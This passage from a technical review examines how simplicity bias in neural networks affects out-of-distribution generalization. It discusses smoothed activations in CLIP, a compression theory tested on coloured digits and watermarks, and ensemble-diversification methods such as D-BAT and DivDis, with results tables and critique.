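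Chang and colleagues followed the same procedure. They used the text encoder's lists for the class captions as the starting weights of a final linear layer, then trained this layer and the image encoder together.

### Two ways to adjust the bias

In two convolutional versions of CLIP, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, the researchers replaced every ReLU with a smoothed version from Hu and Balestriero (2025), in *Curvature Tuning*:

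f(x) = ½ × x × s(βx / (1 − β)) + ½ × (1 − β) × ln(1 + e^(x / (1 − β)))

Here *s* is the S-shaped function s(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). As β approaches 1, the formula becomes the ordinary ReLU, and lower values round off its corner at zero. For inputs of −1, 0 and 1, ReLU gives 0, 0 and 1, while the smoothed version with β = 0.7 gives about −0.04, 0.10 and 0.96. Since ReLU is at one end of the range, adjusting β can only strengthen the simplicity bias relative to ReLU.

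The smoothing does not apply to the transformer version, ViT-B/16, so the researchers adjusted its layer normalization instead. Layer normalization standardizes the signals in a layer and then multiplies them by learned weights. The researchers multiplied these weights by a factor between 0.9 and 1.5. A factor above 1 enlarges the signals, which should make the function more complex, and a factor below 1 should make it simpler.

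### Coarse and fine image detail

To check that the controls worked, Chang and colleagues needed a measure of complexity that, unlike total variation, does not depend on the size of the outputs. They compared the network's responses to coarse and fine detail:

1. Take two images from different classes. Split each into coarse, medium and fine detail with a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves.
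2. Change the coarse detail of one image step by step towards that of the other, and leave the rest as it is.
3. Add up the changes in the output for the image's label, and divide the sum by the distance between the two images' coarse detail.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the fine detail.
5. Divide the coarse-detail result by the fine-detail result.

A higher ratio counts as a stronger simplicity bias. Doubling all the outputs doubles both results and leaves the ratio unchanged.

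In a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, lowering β from 1 to 0.6 raised the ratio from 1.59 to 2.42. Nearly all of this increase came from a weaker response to fine detail. In ResNet-101 the ratio rose from 0.57 to 1.34, with a dip that the researchers attribute to numerical instability. In the transformer it fell from 3.31 at a scale of 0.9 to 2.64 at 1.5. The transformer had the strongest bias by this measure, even at its most complex setting.

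Total variation showed no consistent trend with either control. Chang and colleagues see this as a weakness of the older measure, but the controls may also have changed which details the networks used without changing how irregular their functions were overall. The ratio is only an indirect measure of function complexity, because fine detail in an image is different from high frequency in a function. A network could respond smoothly to fine textures or erratically to broad shapes.

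### Smoother ResNets

The researchers tested the fine-tuned networks on three kinds of shifted data. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built CIFAR-10.1 for *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* by collecting about 2,000 new photographs from the same source as CIFAR-10 and following the original selection procedure as closely as they could. A broad range of classifiers still lost between 4 and 10 percentage points of accuracy on the new photographs. CIFAR-10.2 is a similar reconstruction.

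The iWildCam dataset contains animal photographs from automatic cameras, and its shifted test images come from cameras not used for training. The score is macro F1, which penalizes both missed animals and false identifications and weights rare and common species equally. The table shows scores in percent. The researchers reported iWildCam scores only for β of 0.8 and above.

| Network | β | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | iWildCam, known cameras | iWildCam, new cameras |
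|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.0 (ReLU) | 96.01 | 90.20 | 86.00 | 42.47 | 27.41 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.9 | 96.23 | 90.90 | 86.00 | 46.20 | 27.01 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8 | 96.36 | 91.35 | 87.65 | 44.95 | 28.02 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.7 | 96.69 | 92.30 | 87.15 | – | – |
| ResNet-50 | 0.6 | 96.58 | 91.15 | 87.40 | – | – |
| ResNet-101 | 1.0 (ReLU) | 96.87 | 91.60 | 86.90 | 44.39 | 27.47 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.9 | 97.15 | 91.70 | 87.00 | 48.02 | 30.93 |
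| ResNet-101 | 0.8 | 97.38 | 92.60 | 87.60 | 47.49 | 27.84 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.7 | 97.02 | 92.30 | 88.70 | – | – |
| ResNet-101 | 0.6 | 97.03 | 92.40 | 87.65 | – | – |

On the three CIFAR test sets, no smoothed network did worse than the original. This agrees with the results for the effective-degree penalty, which also raised the accuracy of fine-tuned CLIP models. On iWildCam, smoothing helped by 2.5 to 3.7 points on known cameras. On new cameras, the only large gain was for ResNet-101 at β = 0.9, and most of it disappeared at β = 0.8.

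Part of the improvement on shifted data would be expected from any classifier that did better on the original test set. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared more than 1,000 models on CIFAR-10 and its reconstructions, and found that accuracy on the original test set almost completely determined accuracy on the new ones. In Recht and colleagues' data, each extra point on CIFAR-10 came with about 1.6 extra points on CIFAR-10.1. ResNet-50 gained 0.68 points on CIFAR-10 at β = 0.7, so the expected gain on CIFAR-10.1 was about 1.1 points. The actual gain was 2.1 points, so smoothing may have added about one point specifically on shifted data.

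Smoothing also raised the zero-shot accuracy of the ResNets on most of eight datasets, without further training. For example, ResNet-50 improved from 70.4% to 73.5% on CIFAR-10. However, the researchers reported the best β for each dataset and included the original ReLU among the options, so the reported accuracy could not be lower than the original. Many of the gains were below one point.

### More and less complex transformers

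Only the transformer results show what happens when the bias becomes weaker. A scale of 1.0 is the unmodified network.

| Scale | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | iWildCam, known cameras | iWildCam, new cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (more complex) | 97.85 | 93.90 | 89.30 | 45.28 | 26.63 |
| 1.1 | 97.99 | 93.90 | 88.90 | 46.90 | 26.55 |
| 1.0 | 98.12 | 93.90 | 89.05 | 45.84 | 24.70 |
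| 0.9 (simpler) | 98.04 | 94.70 | 89.25 | 44.29 | 26.63 |

Weakening the bias lowered ordinary CIFAR-10 accuracy slightly, left CIFAR-10.1 accuracy unchanged and moved CIFAR-10.2 accuracy up or down by at most 0.25 points. On iWildCam's new cameras, the more complex networks scored almost two points higher than the unmodified network. Chang and colleagues conclude that the transformer's bias is too strong for this dataset. But the simpler network at 0.9 scored as high on the new cameras as the more complex one at 1.2, so the improvement cannot be attributed to added complexity. The unmodified network may have scored low by chance.

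The researchers also tested the networks on CIFAR-10 images with nine kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise. Here the unmodified transformer was the most accurate, averaging 91.35%. The average fell to 90.85% at a scale of 1.2 and to 90.34% at 1.5, where accuracy was lower for eight of the nine corruptions. It also fell to 90.46% at 0.9, mainly because of one type of noise. Both ResNets did best with moderate smoothing, at β = 0.8.

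Added complexity helped more clearly against gradient-based attacks, which use the slopes of the network's loss to find a tiny change to the pixels that makes its answer wrong. At a scale of 1.5, the transformer's accuracy was 1.4 to 10.8 points higher under all four such attacks, and its ordinary accuracy was only 0.4 points lower. At 1.2, accuracy rose under two of the attacks and fell under the other two. An attack that rearranges pixels and uses only the network's outputs was more successful against the 1.5 version than against the original.

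Chang and colleagues explain the gains by citing earlier work in which resisting such attacks required more complex boundaries between classes. Another possibility is that a more complex function has less informative slopes, which makes misleading images harder to find. One of their tests on the ResNets is consistent with this. They created misleading images using a smoothed ResNet-50 and tried them on an unmodified ResNet-101. With β = 0.7, these images lowered its accuracy to 53.5%, compared with 55.3% for images created with the original ResNet-50. Both sets of images were tested on the same network, so smoothing had made the attack slightly more effective.

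### How much the small differences mean

The CIFAR and iWildCam tables contain single values with no estimate of how much they would vary if training were repeated, so differences of a point or less are weak evidence.

The reconstructed test sets are small. For a network with 90% accuracy on 2,000 images, Recht and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval of 88.6% to 91.3%. This interval is somewhat too wide for comparing two networks on the same images, because the difference depends only on images that one network gets right and the other gets wrong. The transformer's gain of 0.8 points on CIFAR-10.1 amounts to 16 images. If there were 100 images that only one of the networks got right, a 58 to 42 split would produce this gain, and 100 coin tosses give a split at least this uneven about 13% of the time. ResNet-50's gain of 2.1 points, or 42 images, is much harder to attribute to the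 choice of test images.

Training also varies from run to run. *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark that includes iWildCam, reports a standard deviation of 1.3 points between repeated runs on new cameras. If CLIP varied as much, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so the transformer's gain of 1.9 points would be unremarkable, and even ResNet-101's gain of 3.5 points could be due to chance. The consistent improvement of the smoothed ResNets on CIFAR is more convincing, but every comparison for a given network uses the same unmodified run, so if that run was poor, every smoothed setting could look better than it is.

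Ordinary training settings can matter more than the adjustments to the bias. *Finetune like you pretrain* (2022) fine-tuned the same transformer version of CLIP on iWildCam and tuned the learning rate and weight decay. The resulting model scored 48.1 on known cameras and 35.0 on new ones, compared with 24.7 on new cameras for the unmodified network of Chang and colleagues. Results also varied less between repeated runs than in WILDS. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, a tenfold change in the learning rate altered ImageNet accuracy by only 0.3 points but accuracy on shifted data by as much as 8. Rescaling the signals inside a network could affect training in ways similar to changing these settings, regardless of its effect on simplicity.

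### The two-part code

The compression theory of Marty and colleagues compares learning to sending the training labels in as few bits as possible. Suppose that a receiver already has the inputs of *N* training examples and needs the labels. The sender first transmits a model, which takes *L* bits, and then uses the model's predictions to shorten the labels. A label to which the model gave a probability *q* takes log₂(1/q) bits, which is 1 bit for q = 0.5 and about 0.15 bits for q = 0.9. The length of the message is therefore

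total bits = L + sum of log₂(1/q) over all examples

Some of the cost of the labels is unavoidable, because labels can be partly random. If the true probability of a label is 0.9, even a perfect model needs 0.47 bits per example on average. A model that always predicts 0.5 needs 1 bit, which is an excess of 0.53 bits. Writing *D* for a model's average excess per example, the expected length is

L + N × (unavoidable bits + D)

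The unavoidable part is the same for every model, so the best model is the one with the smallest value of

L + N × D

Consider three models that could each classify the same images:

| Model | Model bits (L) | Excess bits per example (D) | Total for N = 1,000 | Total for N = 10,000 | Total for N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious: uses a simple shortcut | 100 | 0.5 | **600** | 5,100 | 50,100 |
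| Robust: uses features that hold everywhere | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,100 | **2,000** | 11,000 |
| Environment-based: also uses complex cues about where an image comes from | 5,000 | 0.02 | 5,020 | 5,200 | **7,000** |

The robust model overtakes the spurious one when 100 + 0.5N = 1,000 + 0.1N, which gives N = 2,250. The environment-based model overtakes the robust one when 1,000 + 0.1N = 5,000 + 0.02N, which gives N = 50,000. The learner therefore uses the shortcut with fewer than 2,250 examples, the robust model with between 2,250 and 50,000, and the environment cues with more than 50,000.

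This range does not always exist. If the robust model took 4,500 bits instead of 1,000, it would need 11,000 examples to overtake the spurious model, but the environment-based model would already beat it at 6,250.

Suppose a complexity-raising intervention halves the weight the learner gives to model bits. Under the formula, both limits would also halve, so the learner would choose the robust model with between 1,125 and 25,000 training examples. With 2,000 examples, it would switch from the shortcut to the robust model and do better on shifted data. With 40,000, it would switch from the robust model to the environment-based one and do worse. The same intervention can therefore help or harm on the same task, depending on the size of the training set.

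### Measuring the bits in a network

Nobody can directly measure how many bits it takes to describe a neural network's function, so Marty and colleagues estimated it from how quickly the network learns. They trained networks on growing amounts of data, measured how well each predicted the next batch of labels, and added up the loss in excess of the fully trained network's. If the excess is 1 bit per example for the first 100 examples and 0.2 bits per example for the next 400, the estimate is 180 bits. This method is called prequential coding. Several of the same researchers had used it in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2025), which showed that minimizing the length of such a code reduces both training error and model complexity.

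Under this definition, a function is simple if the network can learn it from few examples. Lempel-Ziv complexity and total variation, by contrast, can be calculated from the function alone. The definition also makes the theory somewhat circular, because the researchers predicted a network's preferences from how fast the same kind of network learned each feature separately. The predictions could still have failed, since they concern what happens when the features compete.

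### Coloured digits

The experiments used small coloured images of handwritten digits. A fully connected ReLU network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons classified each digit as below 5 or at least 5.

To make the misleading cue the simple one, the researchers divided the images between two environments. In the first, which held 75% of the images, low digits were green and high digits were red. In the second, the colours were reversed. A network that relied only on colour could therefore label 75% of the images correctly, whereas the shape of the digit determined every label. In terms of the theory, the best colour-based model has an excess of 0.81 bits per example, but colour takes fewer bits to learn than shape.

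Marty and colleagues trained networks on training sets of different sizes and tested them on images in which only the colour or only the shape predicted the label. They also shuffled one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. With few examples, the networks relied mainly on colour. With more, they switched to shape, at about the training-set size the theory predicted. When the researchers made colour less reliable, the networks switched with fewer examples. In this setting, more data led the networks to use shape instead of the colour shortcut, without any change to their simplicity bias.

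More data does not always have this effect. *Unraveling the Complexities of Simplicity Bias* reports that enlarging the training set helped less than balancing the different modes, or clusters, of the data. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that extra examples only count against a shortcut if it makes errors. In the MNIST-CIFAR images, the digit predicts every training label, so its excess is zero and no amount of similar data would favour the photograph. By contrast, if the two colour environments were equally common, colour alone would not predict the label.

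### Watermarks

For the opposite case, the researchers made the misleading cue complex. They made the two environments equally common, so colour alone was useless. They also flipped 15% of the labels, which limited a network that used only the digit's shape to 85% accuracy. They then placed a watermark, a random pattern of 32 black or white pixels, in the rightmost column of each image. Each environment had its own set of 50 patterns.

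The watermark identified the environment, and the environment and colour together gave the label, even when it had been flipped. A network that memorized all 100 patterns could therefore get every label right on ordinary test data, gaining about 0.61 bits per example over using the digit alone. But this solution depends on knowing the patterns, so it fails when an image has a new watermark or when the watermark no longer matches the environment.

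Networks relied on the digit most when the training set was of intermediate size. With more data, they switched to the watermark and colour, which made them *less* reliable on shifted data. Larger sets of patterns delayed the switch, as the theory predicts, because the network had more to memorize. Before the switch, the preference for simplicity kept the networks relying on the digit, the feature that works in every environment.

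Across all variations of both experiments, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The networks switched more gradually than the theory implies, using both features near a switching point. This is because each model in the calculation uses a separate set of features, whereas a real network can combine them. Real images also contain many partly reliable cues that are hard to separate. The researchers used a small network and simple images because estimating the number of bits requires training many networks from scratch.

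The experiments varied the data but not the strength of the network's bias. They show that a network can come to rely on complex misleading cues when there is enough data, but the effect of weakening the bias is inferred from the formula.

Pretraining complicates the comparison with CLIP. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network already contains much of the structure it needs, so it can learn complex solutions with fewer additional bits. Fine-tuning might then need fewer examples to reach a robust solution, but also fewer to exploit a complex misleading cue. On iWildCam, for instance, a network could learn to recognize individual cameras by their backgrounds and predict which animals appear there. Chang and colleagues did not test whether their networks did this, so their iWildCam scores cannot show whether a stronger preference for simplicity would prevent it.

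## Ensembles whose members are made to disagree

Whether a weaker simplicity bias helps on shifted data depends on which cue fails after the shift, which is seldom clear from the training data. Diversification methods therefore train several models that all fit the training data but rely on different cues, and someone later picks one using extra information.

On images built around a misleading cue, the best of several models trained to disagree can be far more accurate than an ordinary network, but the gains on other datasets are usually small. Forcing a second model to disagree with a first one that is mostly right makes the second mostly wrong.

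Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give the example of training photographs that show cows on grass and camels on sand. One classifier could go by the animal and another by the ground, and both would label every training image correctly. The correct label for a single photograph of a cow in the desert would be enough to show which classifier to keep.

The members of an ordinary ensemble start from different random weights but usually end up using the same simple cue, as Shah and colleagues found. Diversification methods therefore add a loss term that penalizes similarity between members.

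### Dissimilar input gradients

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, compared models by their input gradients. A model's input gradient lists how fast its top score changes as each input changes, so two models that use the same pixels tend to have similar gradients. The similarity of two models at a training example is the dot product of their gradients:

δ = ∇g₁ · ∇g₂

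The models train in parallel with

total loss = sum of the training losses + λ × sum of δ over all pairs of models and all training examples

Suppose the models take two inputs and the first model has slopes of 2 and 0. Then δ is 2 if the second model has slopes of 1 and 1, and 0 if it has slopes of 0 and 2. Either second model can fit the training examples, but the predictions of the one with δ = 0 diverge more from the first model's as the input moves away from those examples.

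The penalty also falls if the gradients shrink. Halving both gradients divides δ by four, so the method partly acts like a Jacobian penalty, which favours *simpler* functions. Teney and colleagues acknowledge this side effect.

They tested the method on collages of four small images: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. Any one of the four was enough to predict the label in the training data, but only one image predicted it in each test set. The table gives the accuracy of the best model for each test set.

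| Informative part of the test images | Trained with only this part informative | Best of 32 independent models | Best of 32 diversified models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 99.7% | 99.7% | 95.6% |
| House number | 89.7% | 50.0% | 81.8% |
| Clothing | 77.4% | 51.2% | 69.2% |
| Vehicle | 68.7% | 50.1% | 61.1% |

The independent models used only the digit. The diversified collections always included models that used each of the other parts, but no single model did well on all the parts. The best model for house numbers scored 79.3% on them, 51.0% on digits and 51.4% on vehicles. The best digit model scored about four points lower than an ordinary network.

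### Disagreement on unlabelled data

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, compared the models' answers instead of their gradients. Their method, D-BAT, first trains one network in the usual way. It then trains a second network on the same labelled data, with a penalty for agreeing with the first on a separate set of unlabelled images. For two classes, the penalty for one image is

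agreement = −ln( p₁ × (1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁) × p₂ )

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks give to the same class. If both are 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. If the second network changes its answer to 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.20. The second network's total loss is its training loss plus α times the average penalty.

Pagliardini and colleagues proved that this works in a simple case. Each image has a colour and a shape, both either 0 or 1, and in the training data both equal the label. The first network uses only colour. In the unlabelled images, colour and shape always differ, so the second network, which has to disagree with the first, must give the shape as its answer. It must also answer the training examples correctly, and there the label equals the shape, so its answer always equals the shape.

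The researchers chose the better of two networks by accuracy on labelled validation images. The unlabelled images came from the same distribution as the test images. The first three datasets in the table have a cue that predicts every training label but is useless in the test data.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | D-BAT |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% |
| Digit joined to clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% |
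| Digit joined to a vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% |
| Office-Home (household and office objects) | 50.4% | 51.1% |
| Camelyon17 (tumours in tissue images) | 80.3% | 93.1% |

D-BAT gained less than three points when the cue was imperfect or the researchers had not planted one, except on Camelyon17, where the test images come from a hospital that supplied no training images. It still reached 88.8% on that dataset when the unlabelled images came from a third hospital.

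It is unclear how much of the Camelyon17 gain came from disagreement. The best α was 0.000001, the smallest of six values the researchers tried. At that setting, an unlabelled image pulls on the second network's output about a millionth as strongly as a badly misclassified training image does.

The choice of unlabelled images also affects accuracy when there is a planted cue. On images that join digits to vehicles, accuracy was only 58.0% when the unlabelled images showed frogs, cats and other objects instead of cars and trucks.

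Pagliardini and colleagues also tested D-BAT on unshifted data from five classes of CIFAR-10. Four D-BAT networks that pooled their answers were 91.2% accurate, compared with 92% for four independently trained networks.

### Statistically independent answers

Lee and colleagues objected that two models can disagree completely and still use the same cue, because one can simply reverse the other's answers. Their method, DivDis, instead makes the answers statistically independent, so that knowing one model's answer gives no information about the other's. It minimizes the mutual information on unlabelled images:

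I = sum of p(a, b) × log₂( p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) ) over all pairs of answers *a* and *b*

Suppose two models each label half the images 0 and the other half 1. *I* is then 1 bit whether they agree on every image or disagree on every image. It is zero when they agree on half the images that each model labels 0 and half those it labels 1.

The models in DivDis, called heads, share most of one network and differ only at the end. A head that gives every image the same label is also independent of every other head. To rule this out, DivDis adds a loss term that keeps the proportion of images each head assigns to each label close to an expected value.

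Lee and colleagues usually chose between two heads by labelling the 16 images on which the heads disagreed most and keeping the head that got more of them right. On the MNIST-CIFAR images, a single label was enough, and the chosen head was over 75% accurate.

They also modified Waterbirds so that the background predicted every training label, and scored each method on its worst group, for example water birds on land. DivDis reached 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for a plain ensemble of two and 33.4% for their version of the gradient method.

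The advantage was less consistent when the cue was imperfect. A competing method, JTT, trains a second time with more weight on the examples that the first network got wrong. When the researchers tuned each method on labelled groups, JTT did better than DivDis on Waterbirds (86.7% against 85.6%) and much better on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits (81.1% against 55.0%). When they tuned only on average accuracy, DivDis did better on both. On Camelyon17, DivDis reached 90.4%, against 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled images.

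### The cost of forced disagreement

With two classes, when two models disagree, exactly one of them is right. If the first model is right on 90% of the unlabelled images, a second model that disagrees with it on every image is right on only 10%.

Disagreeing on half the images lowers accuracy less. At best, the second model disagrees on the 10% that the first gets wrong and on another 40% that the first gets right, which leaves the second model 60% accurate. The same calculation gives the following limits.

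| First model's accuracy on the unlabelled images | Best possible second model if it disagrees on all images | Best possible second model if it disagrees on half |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 60% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% |

Full disagreement is therefore ideal when the first model is always wrong, and disagreement on half the images is ideal when it is at chance. Neither is good when the first model is accurate, as it usually is on ordinary data. In practice, the training loss counteracts the disagreement term, and giving that term a small weight α limits the harm to accuracy. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that too much disagreement can cause the second network to make errors if the first one generalizes well.

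*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this for points in a square. The true label depends on whether a point is in the left or right half, while a misleading rule labels points by whether they are in the upper or lower half. The training points come only from the upper left and lower right quarters, where this rule gives the true label. The models are straight lines through the centre, and the first model learns the misleading rule.

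If all the unlabelled points come from the other two quarters, the first model is wrong on all of them. D-BAT then learns the true rule. A version of DivDis that trains one model after the other learns a diagonal boundary, which classifies 75% of the whole square correctly.

If the unlabelled points cover all four quarters equally, DivDis finds the true rule. D-BAT learns the exact opposite of the misleading rule and gets every training point wrong. In between, the angle of the DivDis line is

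90° − arctan( (1 − 2r) / (1 − r) )

where *r* is the share of unlabelled points on which the two rules agree. The angle is 45° for r = 0, about 56° for r = 0.25 and 90°, the correct value, for r = 0.5.

This resolves a dispute between the two groups. Pagliardini and colleagues had called mutual information the wrong measure because it gave a diagonal line in a similar example, but all their unlabelled points came from the two quarters where the rules conflict.

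Benoit and colleagues found the same pattern in MNIST-CIFAR images when they varied how often the digit and the vehicle matched in the unlabelled data. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points when the match rate moved away from the one that best suited each method, and adjusting the strength of the disagreement term did not prevent this. The pattern was the same on CelebA, where the models predicted hair colour and gender was the misleading cue, but the differences were small. D-BAT scored 84.6% when the cue was always wrong in the unlabelled data and 82.8% when it was right half the time, while DivDis scored 84.8% and 86.1% in the same two conditions. Choosing the better method in advance would therefore require knowing how often the cue fails in the unlabelled data.

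### Are the additional members more complex?

Teney and colleagues argue that if ordinary training finds the simplest function that fits the data, any collection of different functions has to include more complex ones. The results on the collages fit this account, since the additional models used parts of the image that are harder to learn.

But the argument does not establish how much complexity disagreement adds, and sometimes disagreement adds none. In the square, for example, every candidate is a single straight line. Reversing all of a model's answers also leaves its Lempel-Ziv complexity unchanged.

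The order of training may matter. In a two-dimensional example, Pagliardini and colleagues found that training both networks at once gave more complicated boundaries than training them one after the other, although they judged this from plots. They prefer sequential training because it keeps the simplest solution available, and they say complex features are not their goal. Sequential training worked less well with Teney and colleagues' gradient penalty, because each new model used slightly different pixels of the same digit.

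Benoit and colleagues measured how well an ensemble member fits the network's bias. They labelled images with the member's answers, trained two new networks on these labels, and recorded how often the new networks agreed on other images. High agreement means that networks of this type generalize from the labels in the same way. The test used CIFAR-10 images divided into two classes, with a misleading cue that predicted every training label.

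| Source of the labels | Agreement score | Accuracy of the labels on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.83 | 100% |
| Random labels outside the training set | 0.63 | 50% |
| D-BAT member | 0.82 | 60.1% |
| DivDis member | 0.81 | 57.3% |

The network learned the members' functions about as consistently as it learned the true labels. Training for disagreement had led to another function that the network learns readily rather than to an irregular one. The score measures consistency of learning, not total variation or Lempel-Ziv complexity, so these members could still have been more complex than an ordinary network.

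### Architecture, pretraining and the number of members

The members in that test were also barely better than chance. Benoit and colleagues proved that a large, diverse collection may contain no good model. For *N* test images and two classes, there can be 2N − 1 models that are each at most 50% accurate, with any two agreeing on at most half the images.

Suppose the correct labels for four test images are 1111. Seven models could answer 0000, 1100, 0011, 1010, 0101, 1001 and 0110. Any two of them agree on at most two images, but none gets more than two right. Making models disagree is therefore not enough to produce an accurate one, and the network must also already favour useful functions.

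Pretraining can provide such a preference. On Waterbirds, pretraining ResNet-50 on ImageNet hardly changed the agreement scores, but it raised worst-group accuracy from 25.3% to 59.1% for D-BAT's second member and from 28.9% to 81.3% for the best DivDis member.

In a larger comparison, Benoit and colleagues tried ten combinations of architecture and pretraining. The table shows both D-BAT members for four of them. The Office-Home figures are average accuracies on an image style absent from training. The Waterbirds figures are for the modified version, in which the background predicts every training label.

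| Model and pretraining | Office-Home, first member | Office-Home, second member | Waterbirds worst group, first member | Waterbirds worst group, second member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, with labels | 75.9% | 79.2% | 33.1% | 57.2% |
| Transformer, without labels (MAE) | 61.2% | 61.9% | 11.9% | 55.5% |
| ResNet-50, with labels | 58.3% | 58.2% | 30.1% | 67.7% |
| ResNet-50, without labels (MoCo-v2) | 25.2% | 27.1% | 35.6% | 36.1% |

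On the modified Waterbirds, the second member improved results substantially in three of the four rows but by only half a point in the last. On Office-Home, the improvement was at most about three points in these rows. The choice of model often mattered more than diversification. Using the second-best model instead of the best lost about 10 to 20 points, depending on the method and dataset. No model was best on both datasets.

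The best architecture can also depend on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues constructed two sets of unlabelled images for the same training set. With one set, D-BAT reached 89.2% accuracy using a fully connected network and 56.7% using ResNet18. With the other, the fully connected network reached 55.4% and ResNet18 reached 77.0%.

Adding members did not make up for a poor choice of model. With the labelled transformer on Waterbirds, D-BAT's second member scored 57.1%, and the third, fourth and fifth scored between 44.5% and 45.5%. DivDis got worse with many heads, up to 64, possibly because its loss averages over so many pairs of heads that it no longer separates the heads well.

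In the collages, by contrast, going from 8 to 96 models raised the best accuracy on vehicles from 55.8% to 61.7%. Those images had four separate cues, and many of the models still used the easier ones.

### One good member or a good average

Teney and colleagues argue that poor members do no harm if nobody uses them, since the method only has to produce one good model. They compare choosing that model to selecting a network's settings on validation data, which researchers do anyway. They also expect some loss of accuracy on unshifted data. A classifier that recognizes birds by their shape will make more mistakes than one that uses the blue sky, as long as the sky remains a reliable cue.

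This reply is reasonable, but it means the method depends on the selection step. Validation images from the training distribution cannot be used to identify the model that will do best after a shift. Benoit and colleagues assumed an oracle that always picks the best member, and Teney and colleagues reported the best member on the test data. They argue that an ideal selection method could reach this accuracy, and that other researchers make similar choices less openly when they publish only methods that improved test results.

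The best of 64 models will look better than the average even without diversification, so a fair comparison is between the best of 64 diversified models and the best of 64 independent ones. Teney and colleagues made this comparison on photographs of six activities, such as climbing, with test images that show them in unfamiliar places.

| Training of the 64 models | Average member | Pooled answers | Best member |
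|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 62.0% | 63.1% | 64.9% |
| Jacobian penalty | 63.7% | 64.5% | 67.0% |
| Dissimilar gradients | 64.4% | 66.1% | 67.1% |

They say the average is higher because the more complex models happen to suit this dataset. But the Jacobian penalty, which pushes each model towards a flatter function, produced a best member that was almost as good. The gain in the last column is therefore weak evidence that added complexity helped.

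On PACS, which tests whether a classifier can recognize objects in an unfamiliar visual style, diversification raised the best member's accuracy from 82.9% to 84.2% and the average from 82.0% to 82.9%. To check that the best member was not just lucky on the test images, the researchers had it detect horses and people in a different photo collection. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, it scored 79.7, against 74.6 for the best independent model and 74.1 for the best model with a Jacobian penalty. This result is better evidence for diversification than the small gain on PACS.

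### Disagreement on ImageNet

Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, adapted D-BAT's penalty to ImageNet and removed the need for separate unlabelled images. Their models disagree on hard training examples instead. The penalty for each example has the weight

weight = ensemble's loss on the example / (average loss in the batch)²

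An example with twice the average loss has a weight of 1 when the average loss is 2 and a weight of 4 when it is 0.5, so the pressure to disagree grows as the models improve. To save time, the method compares one random pair of models per batch and trains only the last two layers.

When each ensemble had five members and an oracle picked the best one, a plain ensemble with varied training settings did better than the methods designed for diversity. The new method was more useful when its members' answers were pooled. On ImageNet-R, pooled accuracy was 48.7% with five members and 53.8% with 50, compared with 44.7% for a single model. On ordinary ImageNet images, a five-member version was 85.3% accurate, about the same as a single model (85.4%).

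Much stronger disagreement sharply reduced classification accuracy. When Rubinstein and colleagues tuned the ensemble to detect corrupted images, its five members gave five different answers on nearly every ordinary image. At most one of five different answers can be right, so the average member could not exceed about 20% accuracy. The pooled accuracy was 1.0%. In a version tuned to detect unfamiliar kinds of object, the members gave 1.36 different answers per image on average, and pooled accuracy was 82.9%.

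*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* applies diversification after training, when the network is already in use. Some methods adapt a trained network to unlabelled test images by making its answers more confident, but confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. In five runs that differed only in random seed, the networks ended up almost equally confident, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%.

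One method adapts several copies of the network's normalization layers, uses diversification terms to make the copies differ, and pools their predictions, which avoids having to choose a single copy. It improved on earlier adaptation methods by 1% to 4%. When the network had to adapt to one image at a time, pooling several copies without the diversification terms raised a transformer's average accuracy by about two points, so disagreement accounts for only part of the improvement.

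## Do the losses show that simplicity causes good generalization?

When researchers weaken simplicity bias so that a network learns more complex functions, its accuracy falls. This would show that simplicity causes good generalization if complexity were the only thing that changed, but every intervention also changes something else.

The losses are good evidence that the kinds of solutions neural networks usually learn suit common test problems, but weaker evidence that simplicity is the reason.

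### Three explanations for a loss

Three claims could explain why accuracy falls when complexity rises. The simplicity claim is that, whatever the task, simple functions predict better than complex ones that fit the training data equally well. The matching claim is that a learner predicts best when the functions it tends to learn are about as complex as the target function. The by-product claim is that the intervention reduces accuracy in some other way, such as by making the network harder to train, and that complexity also rises but doesn't cause the loss.

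The simplicity and matching claims predict the same result on simple targets, so a loss on handwritten digits fits both. Testing on a complex target with a learnable pattern can distinguish them. On the remainder tasks, the best prefactor grew as the labels switched more often, which contradicts the simplicity claim and fits the matching claim. But matching doesn't fully explain generalization, since networks of equal complexity differed in accuracy on the regression version of SVHN.

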